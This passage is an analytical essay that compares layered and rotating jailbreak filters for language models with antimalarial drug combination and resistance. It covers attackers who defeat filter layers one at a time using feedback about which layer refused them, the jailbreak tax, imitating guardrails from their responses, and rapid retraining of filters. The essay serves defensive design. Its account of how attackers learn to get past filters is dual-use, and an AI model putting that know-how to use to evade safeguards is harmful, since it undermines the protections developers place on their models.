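The value of layers also depends on what attackers learn from failure. Suppose each of two layers independently lets through one try in 1,000. An attacker who learns only that a try failed needs about a million tries, on average, to get past both. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked a try, and can keep what works on the first layer while changing the rest, needs only about 2,000, or 1,000 per layer. Adding a third such layer would raise the average to about a billion tries for the first attacker but only about 3,000 for the second.

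This is why defenders have good reason to return the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report a 71% success rate for an attack that dealt with the layers one by one. They add in the version on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that this figure assumes attackers know which component blocked them. Some current systems reveal this, though they could withhold it.

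Using the same words for every refusal may not hide which filter blocked a request. When an output classifier stops an answer partway, the user can see that the request got past the input classifier. Holding back the whole answer until the check is finished would hide this, but users would have to wait longer.

Hiding which layer refused a prompt also can't make up for the layers missing the same attacks. If the two layers' misses in the example had a correlation of 0.1, about one try in 10,000 would get past both, so even an attacker with no feedback would need about 10,000 tries instead of a million.

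It also matters whether parasites meet drugs together or separately. If the drugs are always present together and fully effective, a parasite gains nothing from resisting only one. If parasites meet one drug alone, as happens with the partner drug in an artemisinin combination, resistance to that drug can spread first, and resistance to the other can then arise among the descendants of the resistant parasites.

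Filters need not have this weakness, since a developer can make every request pass through all of them. But if one filter is publicly available, an attacker can practise on it alone and then only needs to learn about the others.

Layers also help the developer find and fix weak filters. When an attack gets past one filter but fails at the next, the developer has a record of it before it has done any harm and can retrain the first filter. Anthropic notes that it could also watch for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, so an attacker who needs 2,000 tries might lose several accounts.

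### The cost of more layers

The main drawback of extra filters is that they block more harmless requests, much as each extra drug can add side effects. If two filters each wrongly refuse 1% of harmless requests and either can block a request, together they block 1.99% of harmless requests when their mistakes are independent and about 1.5% when the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. Filters that wrongly refuse the same requests therefore block fewer harmless requests in total, but combining them is less useful if they also miss the same attacks.

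Luo and Han measured how often stacked defences refuse harmless requests on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. PromptGuard and WildGuard together cut attack success by 85% to 90% and refused 1.2% of these prompts. Stacks of four and six defences cut attack success by 92% to 100% but refused 7% to 8% of the prompts. In separate timing tests, the pair added no noticeable delay, while the largest stack added about two seconds to each answer. Ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline requests, so refusals should be rarer in practice.

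Safeguards can also interact in ways that testing each one separately would miss. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one. Together, the safeguards refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. Two of the safeguards altered the prompt or the model's instructions, and their combined effect made the model refuse more often. On a second set of harmless prompts, chosen to provoke mistaken refusals, the seven together refused 398 of 400. Some pairs of drugs likewise cause side effects that neither drug causes alone.

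Better design can greatly reduce refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved training to the same weapons topics as the prototype, refusals fell from 44% of traffic to 1.74%. The final system from Cunningham and colleagues refuses 0.05% of requests, and some of those it refuses may be harmful.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show who gets refused. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' mistakes were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. A filter that most users never notice could therefore still regularly block harmless requests from chemists and biologists.

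## Would rotating filters slow attackers down?

Rotating filters could slow attackers by making them learn a new filter each time. But resting a filter probably wouldn't restore its effectiveness the way resting a drug sometimes does. A drug recovers only if resistant parasites survive or reproduce less well than sensitive ones without the drug, so that sensitive parasites can take over during the rest. Attacks may have little or no such disadvantage while a filter is rested, and people can save them for later.

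### How chloroquine recovered in Malawi

By 1993 chloroquine cured fewer than half of malaria patients in Malawi, which became the first African country to replace it. *Reemergence of Chloroquine-Sensitive Plasmodium falciparum Malaria after Cessation of Chloroquine Use* (Kublin, Cortese and colleagues, 2003) tracked the main genetic marker of resistance in the city of Blantyre. The marker was present in 85% of infections in 1992, 13% in 2000 and none in 2001, and chloroquine cleared all 63 of the symptomless infections treated with it. *Return of chloroquine antimalarial efficacy in Malawi* (Laufer, Thesing and colleagues, 2006) reported a randomised trial in 210 children with malaria. Among those treated according to the protocol, chloroquine failed in 1 of 80, and its replacement, sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, failed in 71 of 87.

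These figures give a rough idea of how much resistance harms parasites when the drug is absent. Between 1992 and 2000, the ratio of resistant to sensitive infections fell about 38-fold, from 5.7 to 0.15. If the fall began when Malawi withdrew the drug, and malaria has six generations a year, resistant parasites did about 8% worse than sensitive ones in each generation. Resistance also appears to be a disadvantage in the laboratory. *Metabolic QTL Analysis Links Chloroquine Resistance in Plasmodium falciparum* describes growing resistant and sensitive parasites together without the drug. After 70 days almost all were sensitive, whatever the starting ratio.

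The recovery also depended on some infections going untreated. According to *Azithromycin plus chloroquine*, sensitive parasites had survived undetected in people without symptoms and spread again once chloroquine was gone. If the drug had reached every infection, there might have been no sensitive parasites left to spread.

It is less clear how long chloroquine would last if Malawi brought it back. In *A Longitudinal Trial Comparing Chloroquine as Monotherapy or in Combination* (2012), Laufer, Thesing and colleagues treated every case of malaria in 640 young children for a year with chloroquine, alone or with another drug. They found the resistance marker in only 2 of 911 infections, both of which also contained sensitive parasites. That is encouraging, but the children lived in a township of about 200,000 people where chloroquine was no longer the standard treatment, so few local parasites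 would have encountered it. NIAID's *Once Effective Anti-Malaria Drug Shows Promise Again in Africa* reports the researchers' warning that resistance would probably return quickly from neighbouring countries if chloroquine became a routine treatment again too soon.

### Why other drugs did not recover

Sensitivity to chloroquine has recovered more slowly elsewhere, or not at all. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the resistance marker fell from 100% of samples in 2000 to 63.9% in 2014 and 28.5% in 2017, according to *Molecular surveillance of anti-malarial drug resistance in Democratic Republic of Congo*. Papua New Guinea stopped using chloroquine in 2010, but *Lack of significant recovery of chloroquine sensitivity in Plasmodium falciparum parasites* found that the share of parasites with the sensitive version of the gene was 2.3% in 2016 and still only 11.7% in 2018. *Plasmodium falciparum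 Chloroquine-pfcrt Resistant Haplotypes in Brazilian Endemic Areas* reports that 94% of 66 samples from Brazil were still resistant about four decades after chloroquine was withdrawn there.

Malawi had the opposite result with its next drug, sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine. It replaced the drug in 2007, but in *The effect of local variation in malaria transmission*, Artimovich, Kapito-Tembo and colleagues (2015) still found the main resistance mutations in more than 95% of samples at all three of their sites. Their earlier genetic analysis had suggested that this resistance reduced the parasites' fitness little, if at all, at least in the city.

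Resistant parasites can also evolve to lose the fitness cost of resistance. *Evolution of Fitness Cost-Neutral Mutant PfCRT Conferring P. falciparum 4-Aminoquinoline Drug Resistance* (Gabryszewski, Dhingra and colleagues, 2016) describes a variant from Cambodia that resists chloroquine and still grows as well as sensitive parasites. It had become the second most common resistant variant in Southeast Asia.

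Resting one drug can even restore resistance to another. *Additional PfCRT mutations driven by selective pressure for improved fitness* describes a mutation detected in Southeast Asia after piperaquine stopped being a first-line partner drug. The mutation helped piperaquine-resistant parasites grow better and made them less resistant to piperaquine, but it also restored their resistance to chloroquine.

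Even a substantial fitness cost may require a long rest. Suppose that the ratio of resistant to sensitive parasites grows by a factor *a* per generation while the drug is in use and shrinks by a factor 1 − *s* while it is not, where *s* is the fitness cost. Each year of use then needs

ln(*a*) / −ln(1 − *s*)

years of rest to bring resistance back to where it started. The table uses the earlier example of a drug that cures every sensitive infection it reaches, with a fitness cost of 10%.

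| Share of infections treated | Growth factor while the drug is in use | Years of rest per year of use |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 1.57 | 4.3 |
| 70% | 3.23 | 11 |

Filters would need longer rests because they normally screen every request. Suppose a filter stops 90% of ordinary attacks, and the attacks that always beat it spread 10% less well for other reasons. Each round of copying with the filter on multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary attacks by nine, and reversing that takes about 21 rounds with the filter off. If resistant attacks have no disadvantage, resting the filter won't reverse the increase at all.

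### What a jailbreak costs the attacker

Some jailbreaks do have a cost, because the answers they obtain are worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this cost. Harmful answers are hard to grade, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's normal accuracy that the jailbreak removes:

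tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% of questions right and a jailbreak lowers this to 45%, the tax is 50%. The calculation leaves out questions the model still refuses, which keeps the quality of the answers separate from the attack's success rate.

The tax was as high as 92% for one attack on mathematics questions and close to zero for others. Attacks with similar success rates could have very different taxes. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers reworded mathematics problems to sound dangerous so that the model's existing refusal training would apply. Two attacks then got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

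Since success and tax are not closely linked, attackers can look for a jailbreak that works well and has a low tax. The tax may also fall as models improve, without any effort by attackers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by researchers at Anthropic, tested its 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, it used the most effective of ten ways of asking for the answer, as a careful attacker might. The jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when it could reason at length.

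Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement when they compared Llama models of different sizes. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. Of the 28 jailbreaks in the Claude study, 19 disguise the text of the request, and more capable models understand disguised text better.

The loss of accuracy from jailbreaks persisted longest on questions that needed reasoning. Averaged over all the Claude models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 carried out a task as an agent, a smaller group of jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. An attacker who wants help with a long project may therefore lose more of the model's performance than one who wants a fact. But five sets of questions are too few to establish the pattern, and the questions were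 harmless substitutes for the dangerous requests attackers would make.

One attack in the study had almost no tax. It got past Anthropic's deployed classifier with 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests, and reduced accuracy by less than 5% on the three models that the classifier protects. Versions that were better at evading the classifier did no more damage to the answers. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the classifier, and some of those that often got past it reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The paper recommends that developers not rely on the tax when they argue that a model is safe to release.

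### Why the tax is only partly a fitness cost

The jailbreak tax is the accuracy a jailbroken model loses relative to an unrestricted one. A fitness cost would be the accuracy lost by using an attack that beats a filter instead of a simpler one that doesn't, on a model without that filter. The simpler attack still has to get past refusal training, so it may also have a tax. If the simpler attack loses 5% of the model's accuracy and the filter-beating attack loses 15%, the filter-beating attack's answers are about 10.5% less accurate than the simpler attack's. Only that difference could help the simpler attack spread while the filter is out of rotation.

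Even then, the difference matters only if it affects what people copy. A slower-growing parasite leaves fewer descendants, but a jailbreak that gives worse answers can still become popular if its users can't tell. People who ask for dangerous technical help often can't check what they get. The tax also leaves out drawbacks that users would notice, such as having to paste in a very long prompt or wait for a slow answer. Nobody seems to have measured whether jailbreaks with a lower tax spread further.

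A high tax still limits the harm from successful attacks, but only while the filter is in use, which is a reason to keep it on.

### Why saved attacks do not fade

A resistant parasite lineage has to keep infecting people to survive. If it does slightly worse than its competitors in every generation, it becomes rare and may die out. A saved prompt has no competitors, so it can be absent from forums for a year and work as well as before when the filter it beats comes back. Only one person needs to have kept a copy and repost it. Research collections such as Shen and colleagues' also preserve old jailbreaks.

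If a filter rests for 20 rounds of copying, and attacks that can beat it are copied 10% less than other attacks in each round, their ratio to other attacks falls about eightfold. When the filter returns, the ninefold advantage in the example above reverses that fall in one round, even if nobody has saved any attacks. Someone with a saved copy can reverse it sooner.

Saved attacks go out of date when other safeguards change. The November 2023 update of GPT-3.5 stopped most of the older jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested. If a developer brought back an old filter after such an update, many of the attacks that once beat the filter would fail against the model. They would fail because of the update, so the developer could have kept the filter on throughout.

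Before bringing a filter back, a developer could run it on current traffic without letting it block anything and count how many attacks it would have stopped. This would resemble the surveys of resistance markers that preceded the chloroquine trial in Malawi. The test would show how well the filter stops the attacks people are using now, but it wouldn't cover attacks they have saved.

### Making attackers start again

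The strongest argument for rotating filters is that an attacker can spend days learning how a particular filter behaves, and changing the filter may make that work useless. This argument doesn't appear in the malaria models, because parasites don't study a drug. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) shows that attackers can build a close imitation of a filter from its responses. Among other countermeasures, it suggests continually changing the filter's rules so that attackers have no stable target to imitate.

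How much rotating filters helps depends on how attackers search. Suppose two attackers would each take ten days on average to beat a filter that never changes. The first tries unrelated ideas until one works. The second needs ten discoveries that build on one another, each taking a day on average, and loses all of them when the filter changes. The table shows how long each attacker would need on average if every new filter is as strong as the last.

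| Filter changes | Days needed, unrelated ideas | Days needed, ten discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 10 |
| Every 14 days | 10 | 11 |
| Every 7 days | 10 | 40 |
| Every 5 days | 10 | 156 |

Rotation doesn't slow the first attacker, because the next idea is as likely to beat the new filter as the old one. It can nearly stop the second attacker, but only if the filter changes before the search would normally finish. Rotation also loses most of its benefit when the attacker learns lessons that apply to every filter. For example, if the attacker has to make the first five discoveries only once, the last figure in the table falls from 156 days to about 13.

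Rotation should therefore help most when each filter is already hard to beat. If a universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find, as in the UK AI Security Institute's test, attackers could use it for most of the week even if the filter changed weekly. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the bounty on Anthropic's latest system, so frequent changes might add a lot of protection there if the replacements are equally good.

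Automated attackers may find it easy to start again when the filter changes. *Red-TTT* (2026) trained an automated attacker against a small open model, with one of three guard models screening the requests in each run. The attacks succeeded 59% to 63% of the time with each guard, compared with 77.5% with no guard. The attacker did about as well against guards from other developers as against the one from the same family as the target. Rotating these guards would force the attacker to retrain, but none would be much harder to beat than the others. The delay would depend on how long retraining takes compared with how long each guard stays in use.

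### Choosing a defence at random

A developer could also vary the defence from one request to the next. "Moving target" defences do this by switching between whole models. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) also describes changing a model's internal settings. Switching between filters from one request to the next would be the closest counterpart to multiple first-line therapies for malaria.

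The comparison with malaria fails when an attack is blocked, because a parasite exposed to a drug it doesn't resist dies, whereas an attacker can send the same prompt again. Suppose a prompt always gets past one of three filters and never gets past the other two. If the developer picks one filter at random for each request, the prompt has an 87% chance of getting through at least once in five tries, but it would never get through if every request had to pass all three. A persistent attacker facing randomly chosen filters also has to beat only the weakest one.

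However, choosing filters at random makes each one harder to study. An attacker whose prompt is blocked doesn't know which filter blocked it. With three filters in equal use, the attacker has to send the same prompt eight times to be 95% sure a particular filter has checked it. Testing each idea therefore takes several times as many tries, and the developer sees all the failures.

Giving each account a fixed filter would stop an attacker from resending a prompt on the same account until it reaches a weaker filter. But the attacker could study that fixed filter over time, and someone with several accounts could still look for the weakest one.

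*Guardians and Offenders* describes a moving target test in which attack success fell to zero. Choosing models at random may not alone explain this, because it should only bring an attack's success rate to the average for the models in use. If one of those models remained vulnerable, some attacks should still have worked. The defence may also have done something else, or the test may have been too small to catch the remaining successes.

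### Replacing a filter when it fails

Developers mostly change their filters after an attack gets through, which corresponds to adaptive cycling of malaria drugs. But a developer can change a filter much sooner than a country can switch drugs, perhaps before many people have copied the attack.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a developer could learn from a single example of a jailbreak. For each of six kinds of jailbreak, a language model was given one successful example and wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks. The researchers then trained an input filter on these attacks and on harmless requests. Attack success fell more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold for altered versions that the filter had not seen. Refusals of harmless requests hardly rose.

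Without the generated examples, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average across the two test sets, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of examples. Another method, which blocked requests containing certain text patterns, also worked well on attacks of the same kinds but much less well on altered versions. An attacker may therefore have little to relearn after a narrow fix.

These results show that a filter can generalise from very few attacks, but the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so nobody in the main tests was adapting to the updated filter. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and they warned that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks to exploit it. A quick response also doesn't help if the first harmful answer is enough to cause a disaster.

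Later work has turned the idea into continual updating. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) argues for this using the example of LlamaGuard, an existing filter that blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but did substantially worse when three unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak disguised them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six rounds of updates to a commercially used filter. Each round started when the developers confirmed a new threat, either a jailbreak technique or a type of harmful request that the filter didn't cover. The system generated and checked examples of the threat, used the current filter to select among them, then trained that filter further to produce the next version.

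*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that leaves the protected model unchanged. The defence starts with an empty memory and adds safety rules as attacks occur, and the model uses these rules when it answers.

### Keeping old protections

These systems update in response to failure, but they don't rotate the way a malaria programme does. When a country replaces one ACT with another, parasites no longer encounter the old partner drug. An updated filter is meant to keep blocking both old and new attacks. An attack then has to get past everything the filter has learned so far, so the updates form a growing combination. The weekly retraining by Piet and colleagues worked the same way, because each new detector trained on all the earlier data.

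In malaria treatment, the closest equivalent to adding a new filter while keeping the old one is adding a third drug to an artemisinin-based combination therapy (ACT) instead of replacing the second. That works poorly if parasites already resist one of the drugs, but a filter that has failed against one new attack usually still blocks thousands of old ones. Removing the filter would let anyone who had saved those attacks use them again.

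A developer can still get the main benefit of rotation without giving up old protections. It could keep several filters that all block the known attacks, and either switch between them or retrain them often enough that attackers have to relearn their details. But if running several filters on every request adds negligible overhead, combining them is safer against known attacks than using one at a time.

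Each added protection can wrongly block some harmless requests, and these errors add up. For example, 50 separate rules that each wrongly blocked 0.05% of harmless requests would together block about 2.5% if their mistakes were independent. Developers can avoid some of these errors by training a single filter on all the attacks, as Peng and colleagues did, adjusting its threshold to keep refusals near their original level. But retraining can make a filter worse at recognising attacks it used to stop, so developers also need to save old attacks and test every new version against them.

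## Do weak or outdated filters breed stronger attacks, as low drug levels breed resistance?

Low drug levels do breed resistance in malaria, but only when there is enough drug to stop sensitive parasites and too little to stop resistant ones. Weak filters probably don't have the same effect on jailbreaks. If most attacks get through, attackers have little reason to switch to better ones, so a strict filter should select for better attacks faster than a weak one. The main exception would be if beating a weak filter taught attackers how to beat a strong one, and there is little evidence on that.

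### How long a fading drug selects

Suppose that a drug's level in the blood halves every *h* days, and that resistant parasites survive up to *R* times the level that sensitive ones can. The window of selection, when the drug still stops sensitive parasites but not resistant ones, then lasts

*h* × log₂(*R*) days

Twofold resistance therefore gives a window of one half-life, which is one to three hours for artemisinin and 20 to 30 days for piperaquine. The window's length doesn't depend on the dose. Doubling the dose only delays the window by one half-life.

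Real drugs are more complicated, because the level of a drug such as piperaquine falls in several phases. Kay and Hastings (2015), in *Measuring windows of selection for anti-malarial drug treatments*, put piperaquine's window for twofold resistance at 10 days. They wanted to know whether clinical trials measure these windows correctly. Trials compare how soon resistant and sensitive infections show up in patients after treatment. But a new infection starts with about 100,000 parasites leaving the liver, and microscopy can't detect it until there are about 100 million. At tenfold growth every two days, that takes six days, though leftover drug can slow this growth.

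Kay and Hastings simulated 5,000 patients who each took an ACT on the same day. On every later day, a new batch of parasites left the liver, and the model recorded whether it would survive the remaining drug. The researchers repeated this with increasingly resistant parasites. They defined the true window as the time between the day half of the more resistant infections could survive and the day half of the less resistant ones could. Then they calculated what a trial that followed the same patients for 63 days would have reported.

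| Treatment | Resistance to the partner drug | True window | Window a trial would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumefantrine ACT | Normal compared with 15-fold | 17 days | 8 to 9 days |
| Mefloquine ACT | Normal compared with 15-fold | 37 days | 4 to 6 days |
| Piperaquine ACT | Normal compared with twofold | 10 days | 3 days |
| Piperaquine ACT | Twofold compared with fivefold | 1 day | 5 to 7 days |

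Trials could underestimate the window by up to 9 days for the lumefantrine ACT, 33 for the mefloquine ACT and 7 for the piperaquine ACT. The usual analysis leaves out patients who have no new infection by day 63. In many of them the drug was still stopping sensitive parasites, so the sensitive infections left in the analysis are unusually early. Counting these patients as if they had been infected on day 70 brought the estimate for the lumefantrine ACT to 16 days, close to the true 17. It didn't help with the mefloquine ACT, which protected too many patients for too long.

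The last row of the table shows an error in the other direction. Parasites with twofold and fivefold resistance can survive from almost the same day, but the less resistant ones may grow more slowly in the leftover drug and so become visible later. An earlier paper, *Estimating the window of selection of antimalarial drugs using field data* (Winter and Hastings, 2012), found that field estimates were generally about right for resistance of tenfold or more. The size of the error evidently depends on how researchers model the drug and analyse the trial.

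Even a window of a few weeks adds up when people take a drug often. Kay and Hastings give the example of sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine. In one study, parasites with a particular resistance mutation reappeared 15 days after treatment, and parasites without it only after 50 days, so the window was 35 days. Someone who takes five courses a year, far enough apart that the windows don't overlap, spends 5 × 35 = 175 days, or nearly half the year, in windows that favour the mutation. The simulated patients averaged 16 new infections a year. At that rate, seven or eight infections would arrive during a window.

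Taking fewer courses reduces the total days of selection. With a 15-day window, going from six courses a year to two cuts the total from 90 days to 30. Kay and Hastings therefore think that better diagnosis, which avoids giving antimalarials for fevers that aren't malaria, may slow resistance more than trials suggest.

### When the partner drug is on its own

While artemisinin is present, it closes the window completely, because it kills parasites that resist the partner drug. In the simulations, the chance that a new infection would survive rose most sharply between the second and third days after treatment began, when the artemisinin disappeared. Ten days after a course of the piperaquine ACT, when only piperaquine remained, a new infection had a 40% chance of establishing itself if the parasites were sensitive to piperaquine, 68% if they were twofold resistant and 95% if they were fivefold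 resistant.

A partner drug with a shorter half-life would help slow the spread of resistance. *Potential Impact of Intermittent Preventive Treatment (IPT) on Spread of Drug-Resistant Malaria*, a modelling study, compared sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, whose ingredients have half-lives of 81 and 116 hours, with a combination whose ingredients have half-lives of about 12 and 20 hours. Partly resistant parasites spread less with the shorter-lived drugs, but the advantage was smaller against more resistant parasites and negligible where transmission was high.

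*The influence of biological, epidemiological, and treatment factors* found that resistance to short-lived drugs like artemisinin spread more slowly if the drug stayed in the body longer, since partly resistant parasites still die with enough exposure. Resistance to the long-lived partner drug spread faster with a longer half-life, because drug levels spent more time in the range that kills sensitive parasites but not resistant ones. Poor adherence sped up resistance to both kinds of drug.

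The same study found an exception to the rule that resistance evolves more readily where malaria is rare. When most patients could get treatment, mild resistance to a drug that stays in the body for a long time spread faster in places with more malaria. People there fell ill more often and so took the drug more often, which meant more of them had some left in their blood.

Resistance to the partner drug then helps artemisinin resistance spread, as other models also found. In this model it was the most important factor in that spread, and artemisinin resistance usually declined while the partner drug still worked. This order fits Southeast Asia, where parasites resistant to piperaquine and mefloquine were present before artemisinin resistance appeared.

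The leftover drug matters more for spreading resistance than for creating it. *Temporal distribution of Plasmodium falciparum recrudescence following artemisinin-based combination therapy* cites earlier estimates that resistant parasites caught from someone else had an advantage from day 20 to day 39 after treatment with the lumefantrine ACT, while a new mutant arising in the patient could get established only between days 24 and 27.

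Combining drugs with matching half-lives would avoid the problem, but Plowe (2022), in *Malaria chemoprevention and drug resistance*, sees little alternative to mismatched half-lives with the drugs available. Triple ACTs could have the same problem if one of the two partner drugs stays in the body longer than the other.

### What too small a dose does

Resistance can also develop when an infection survives treatment. White, Pongtavornpinyo and colleagues (2009), in *Hyperparasitaemia and low dosing are an important source of anti-malarial drug resistance*, point out that the danger comes from intermediate doses. A very low dose doesn't select for resistance because sensitive parasites survive it too, and neither does a dose high enough to kill every parasite.

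A new mutation usually starts in one parasite among billions. To infect a mosquito, that parasite's descendants have to number about 100 million, which takes 16 days if they multiply tenfold every two days. They also have to make up a reasonable share of the infection by then, which can happen if the treatment suppresses the sensitive parasites but fails to cure the patient. White and colleagues conclude that new resistance almost always spreads from infections that return after treatment.

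Some patients are much more likely to have such infections. On the Thailand-Myanmar border, treatment with artesunate and mefloquine failed in about 5% of patients overall, but in about 30% of those with more than 4% of their red blood cells infected. People who absorb a drug poorly will probably do so again if retreated. A small group of patients could therefore account for much of the new resistance.

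Underdosing is common even in trials. Price and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Dosing Regimens on the Antimalarial Efficacy of Dihydroartemisinin-Piperaquine*, pooled data on 7,072 patients from 26 studies of the piperaquine ACT. They found that 20.3% of all patients, and 28.6% of children aged one to four, got less piperaquine than the minimum WHO recommended. The main cause was that clinics give the same number of tablets to everyone within a range of weights, so the heaviest patients in each range get too little for their size. Staff watched most of the patients in these studies swallow the tablets, so patients outside trials may well get less.

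A commentary on these data, *Artemisinin Combination Therapy*, notes that a lower dose of piperaquine predicted a higher risk that the infection would return. Cure rates still exceeded 90%. The link between returning infections and the spread of resistance is an inference. A similar pooled analysis, *Artemether-lumefantrine treatment of uncomplicated Plasmodium falciparum malaria*, also found a higher risk of treatment failure in very young children, especially if they were underweight.

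Underdosing may have helped resistance to mefloquine spread. According to *Pharmacokinetic and Pharmacodynamic Considerations in Antimalarial Dose Optimization*, some researchers argue that introducing the drug at 15 mg per kilogram of body weight gave resistant parasites a powerful advantage, and that 25 mg would have cured many of those infections. *The Impact of Antimalarial Use* (Brock, Gibbs and colleagues, 2017), a review of 37 modelling papers, includes a model that supports this. But it also includes a paper on another drug, pyrimethamine, that recommended giving high doses to less than a quarter of the population, because wider use made resistance more likely to emerge in its model.

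These results conflict less than they seem to. *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* disputes Fleming's advice to use enough penicillin. It argues that strong treatment leaves fewer microbes to mutate, but gives any that are already resistant a bigger advantage by killing their competitors. *Rapid Response to Selection, Competitive Release and Increased Transmission Potential* describes an experiment with malaria in rodents, in which parasites bred to survive an artemisinin drug reached their highest numbers in the animals that got the most treatment.

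Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, show that the two effects together typically make resistance most likely at some intermediate strength of treatment. A higher dose may therefore help or hurt, depending on which side of that peak it falls. It helps if patients can tolerate enough of the drug to kill partly resistant parasites, as they initially could with mefloquine. If resistant parasites can already survive the highest safe dose, raising the dose mostly removes the drug-sensitive parasites that compete with them.

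### Treating everyone at once

Health authorities sometimes try to eliminate malaria from an area by treating everybody who lives there, infected or not. This approach, called mass drug administration, seems likely to breed resistance, and early campaigns did. Plowe describes an experiment in Tanzania more than 60 years ago in which villagers took pyrimethamine every week. Resistance rose quickly and also appeared in untreated villages, especially the nearest ones. When researchers repeated the experiment in a village in Mali 45 years later, resistance mutations multiplied within weeks. But both experiments used pyrimethamine alone, and early campaigns often used doses too low to cure an infection.

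A WHO expert group commissioned a model of what modern campaigns might do. *Antimalarial mass drug administration in large populations* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2023) used an updated version of the individual-based model behind the main studies of mixing. One set of simulations covered 40,000 people in an area where 2% of young children had detectable malaria. In each of up to four rounds, five weeks apart, roughly 80% of people took a three-day course of the piperaquine ACT. After the campaign, patients with symptoms again took the usual drugs, mainly the lumefantrine ACT. The researchers then tracked simulated resistance for 20 years.

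The campaign did no harm if no parasites came in from outside. The main artemisinin resistance mutation typically stayed in fewer than 1% of parasites, and four rounds eliminated malaria in 44% of simulations. But when a new parasite arrived every ten days, with a 50% chance of carrying the mutation, the campaign increased resistance. After five years, the median share of parasites with the mutation was 23% without a campaign, 30% after one round and 58% after four.

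Nguyen and colleagues found that a campaign speeds up resistance only if it cuts the number of parasites drastically without eliminating them, resistant parasites are present or arrive from elsewhere, and routine treatment keeps favouring resistance afterwards.

The first condition matters because the campaign removes sensitive infections, so a resistant one starts as a larger share of those that remain. Four rounds typically left 16 infected people at the lowest point when no parasites were arriving. One resistant infection among 16 sensitive ones starts at a ratio of 1 to 16, whereas among 1,000 it would start at 1 to 1,000. If resistance has a 10% advantage per generation and malaria has six generations a year, it would take about seven years to rise from the lower ratio to the higher one.

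More surprisingly, the drug given in the campaign caused little of the selection for resistance. The campaign lasts 17 weeks, but parasite numbers stay low for months or years, and routine treatment favours resistant parasites throughout that time. When the researchers replaced the routine drug with a combination that contained no artemisinin, resistance declined after the campaign. The share of people who took part in each round had almost no effect on how soon resistance reached 25%.

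Treating more of the patients who fall ill afterwards makes elimination more likely, but if malaria survives, the extra treatment adds to the selection for resistance. The outcome of any single campaign is hard to predict because so few parasites are left. When resistant parasites arrived regularly, the share of parasites with the mutation after five years ranged from 2% to nearly all.

The field evidence is reassuring but doesn't test the dangerous case. *Effect of mass dihydroartemisinin–piperaquine administration in southern Mozambique* (Gupta, Galatas and colleagues, 2020) studied a district of about 48,000 people, where four rounds of mass treatment over two years each reached 58% to 72% of residents. It compared 99 infections from before the campaign with 112 from afterwards. None of the infections had the known artemisinin resistance mutations. A genetic marker of piperaquine resistance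 appeared in 3 of 61 samples before the campaign and 2 of 59 after.

With so few samples, a mutation carried by 2% or 3% of parasites could easily have been missed. The later samples were taken three months after the last round, whereas the simulated rise in resistance took years. The district also showed no sign of artemisinin resistance, so the model would not have predicted a rise there anyway.

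Myanmar is a better test, since artemisinin resistance was already common there. Plowe reports that after a mass campaign in the east of the country, the share of parasites with artemisinin resistance mutations fell from 86% to 57%. He found no evidence that modern campaigns with ACTs increase resistance, though few studies have tested this. Kay and Hastings had warned that mass treatment would drive resistance much more than people thought, because the windows of selection are longer. Plowe thinks that warning doesn't fit well with what has happened since.

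### An old filter doesn't fade

A filter becomes less effective only because people start using other prompts, and running the old version again doesn't stop those prompts. This differs from a drug, which wears off even if the parasites don't change and regains its original effect with a second dose.

The selection also differs in how long it lasts. Leftover drug favours resistant parasites for a few weeks, until sensitive parasites can survive again. An outdated filter keeps blocking the old attacks, so attacks that get past it keep their advantage for as long as the filter is in use.

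An ageing filter would therefore select for attacks unlike those in its training data. Piet and colleagues tested an ageing detector, but the attackers had never encountered it, so the test can't show whether this selection happens.

The closest parallel to a partner drug left on its own is a pair of filters of which the developer updates only one. Suppose each filter independently stops 90% of attacks, so 1% get past both. If people then find a kind of attack that the outdated filter never stops, they only have to get past the updated one, and 10% of those attacks succeed. Unlike the half-life of piperaquine, this mismatch is easy to correct, because the developer can retrain both filters on the same schedule. None of the studies of layered filters described earlier tested a pair of different ages.

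### A weaker filter on a cheaper model

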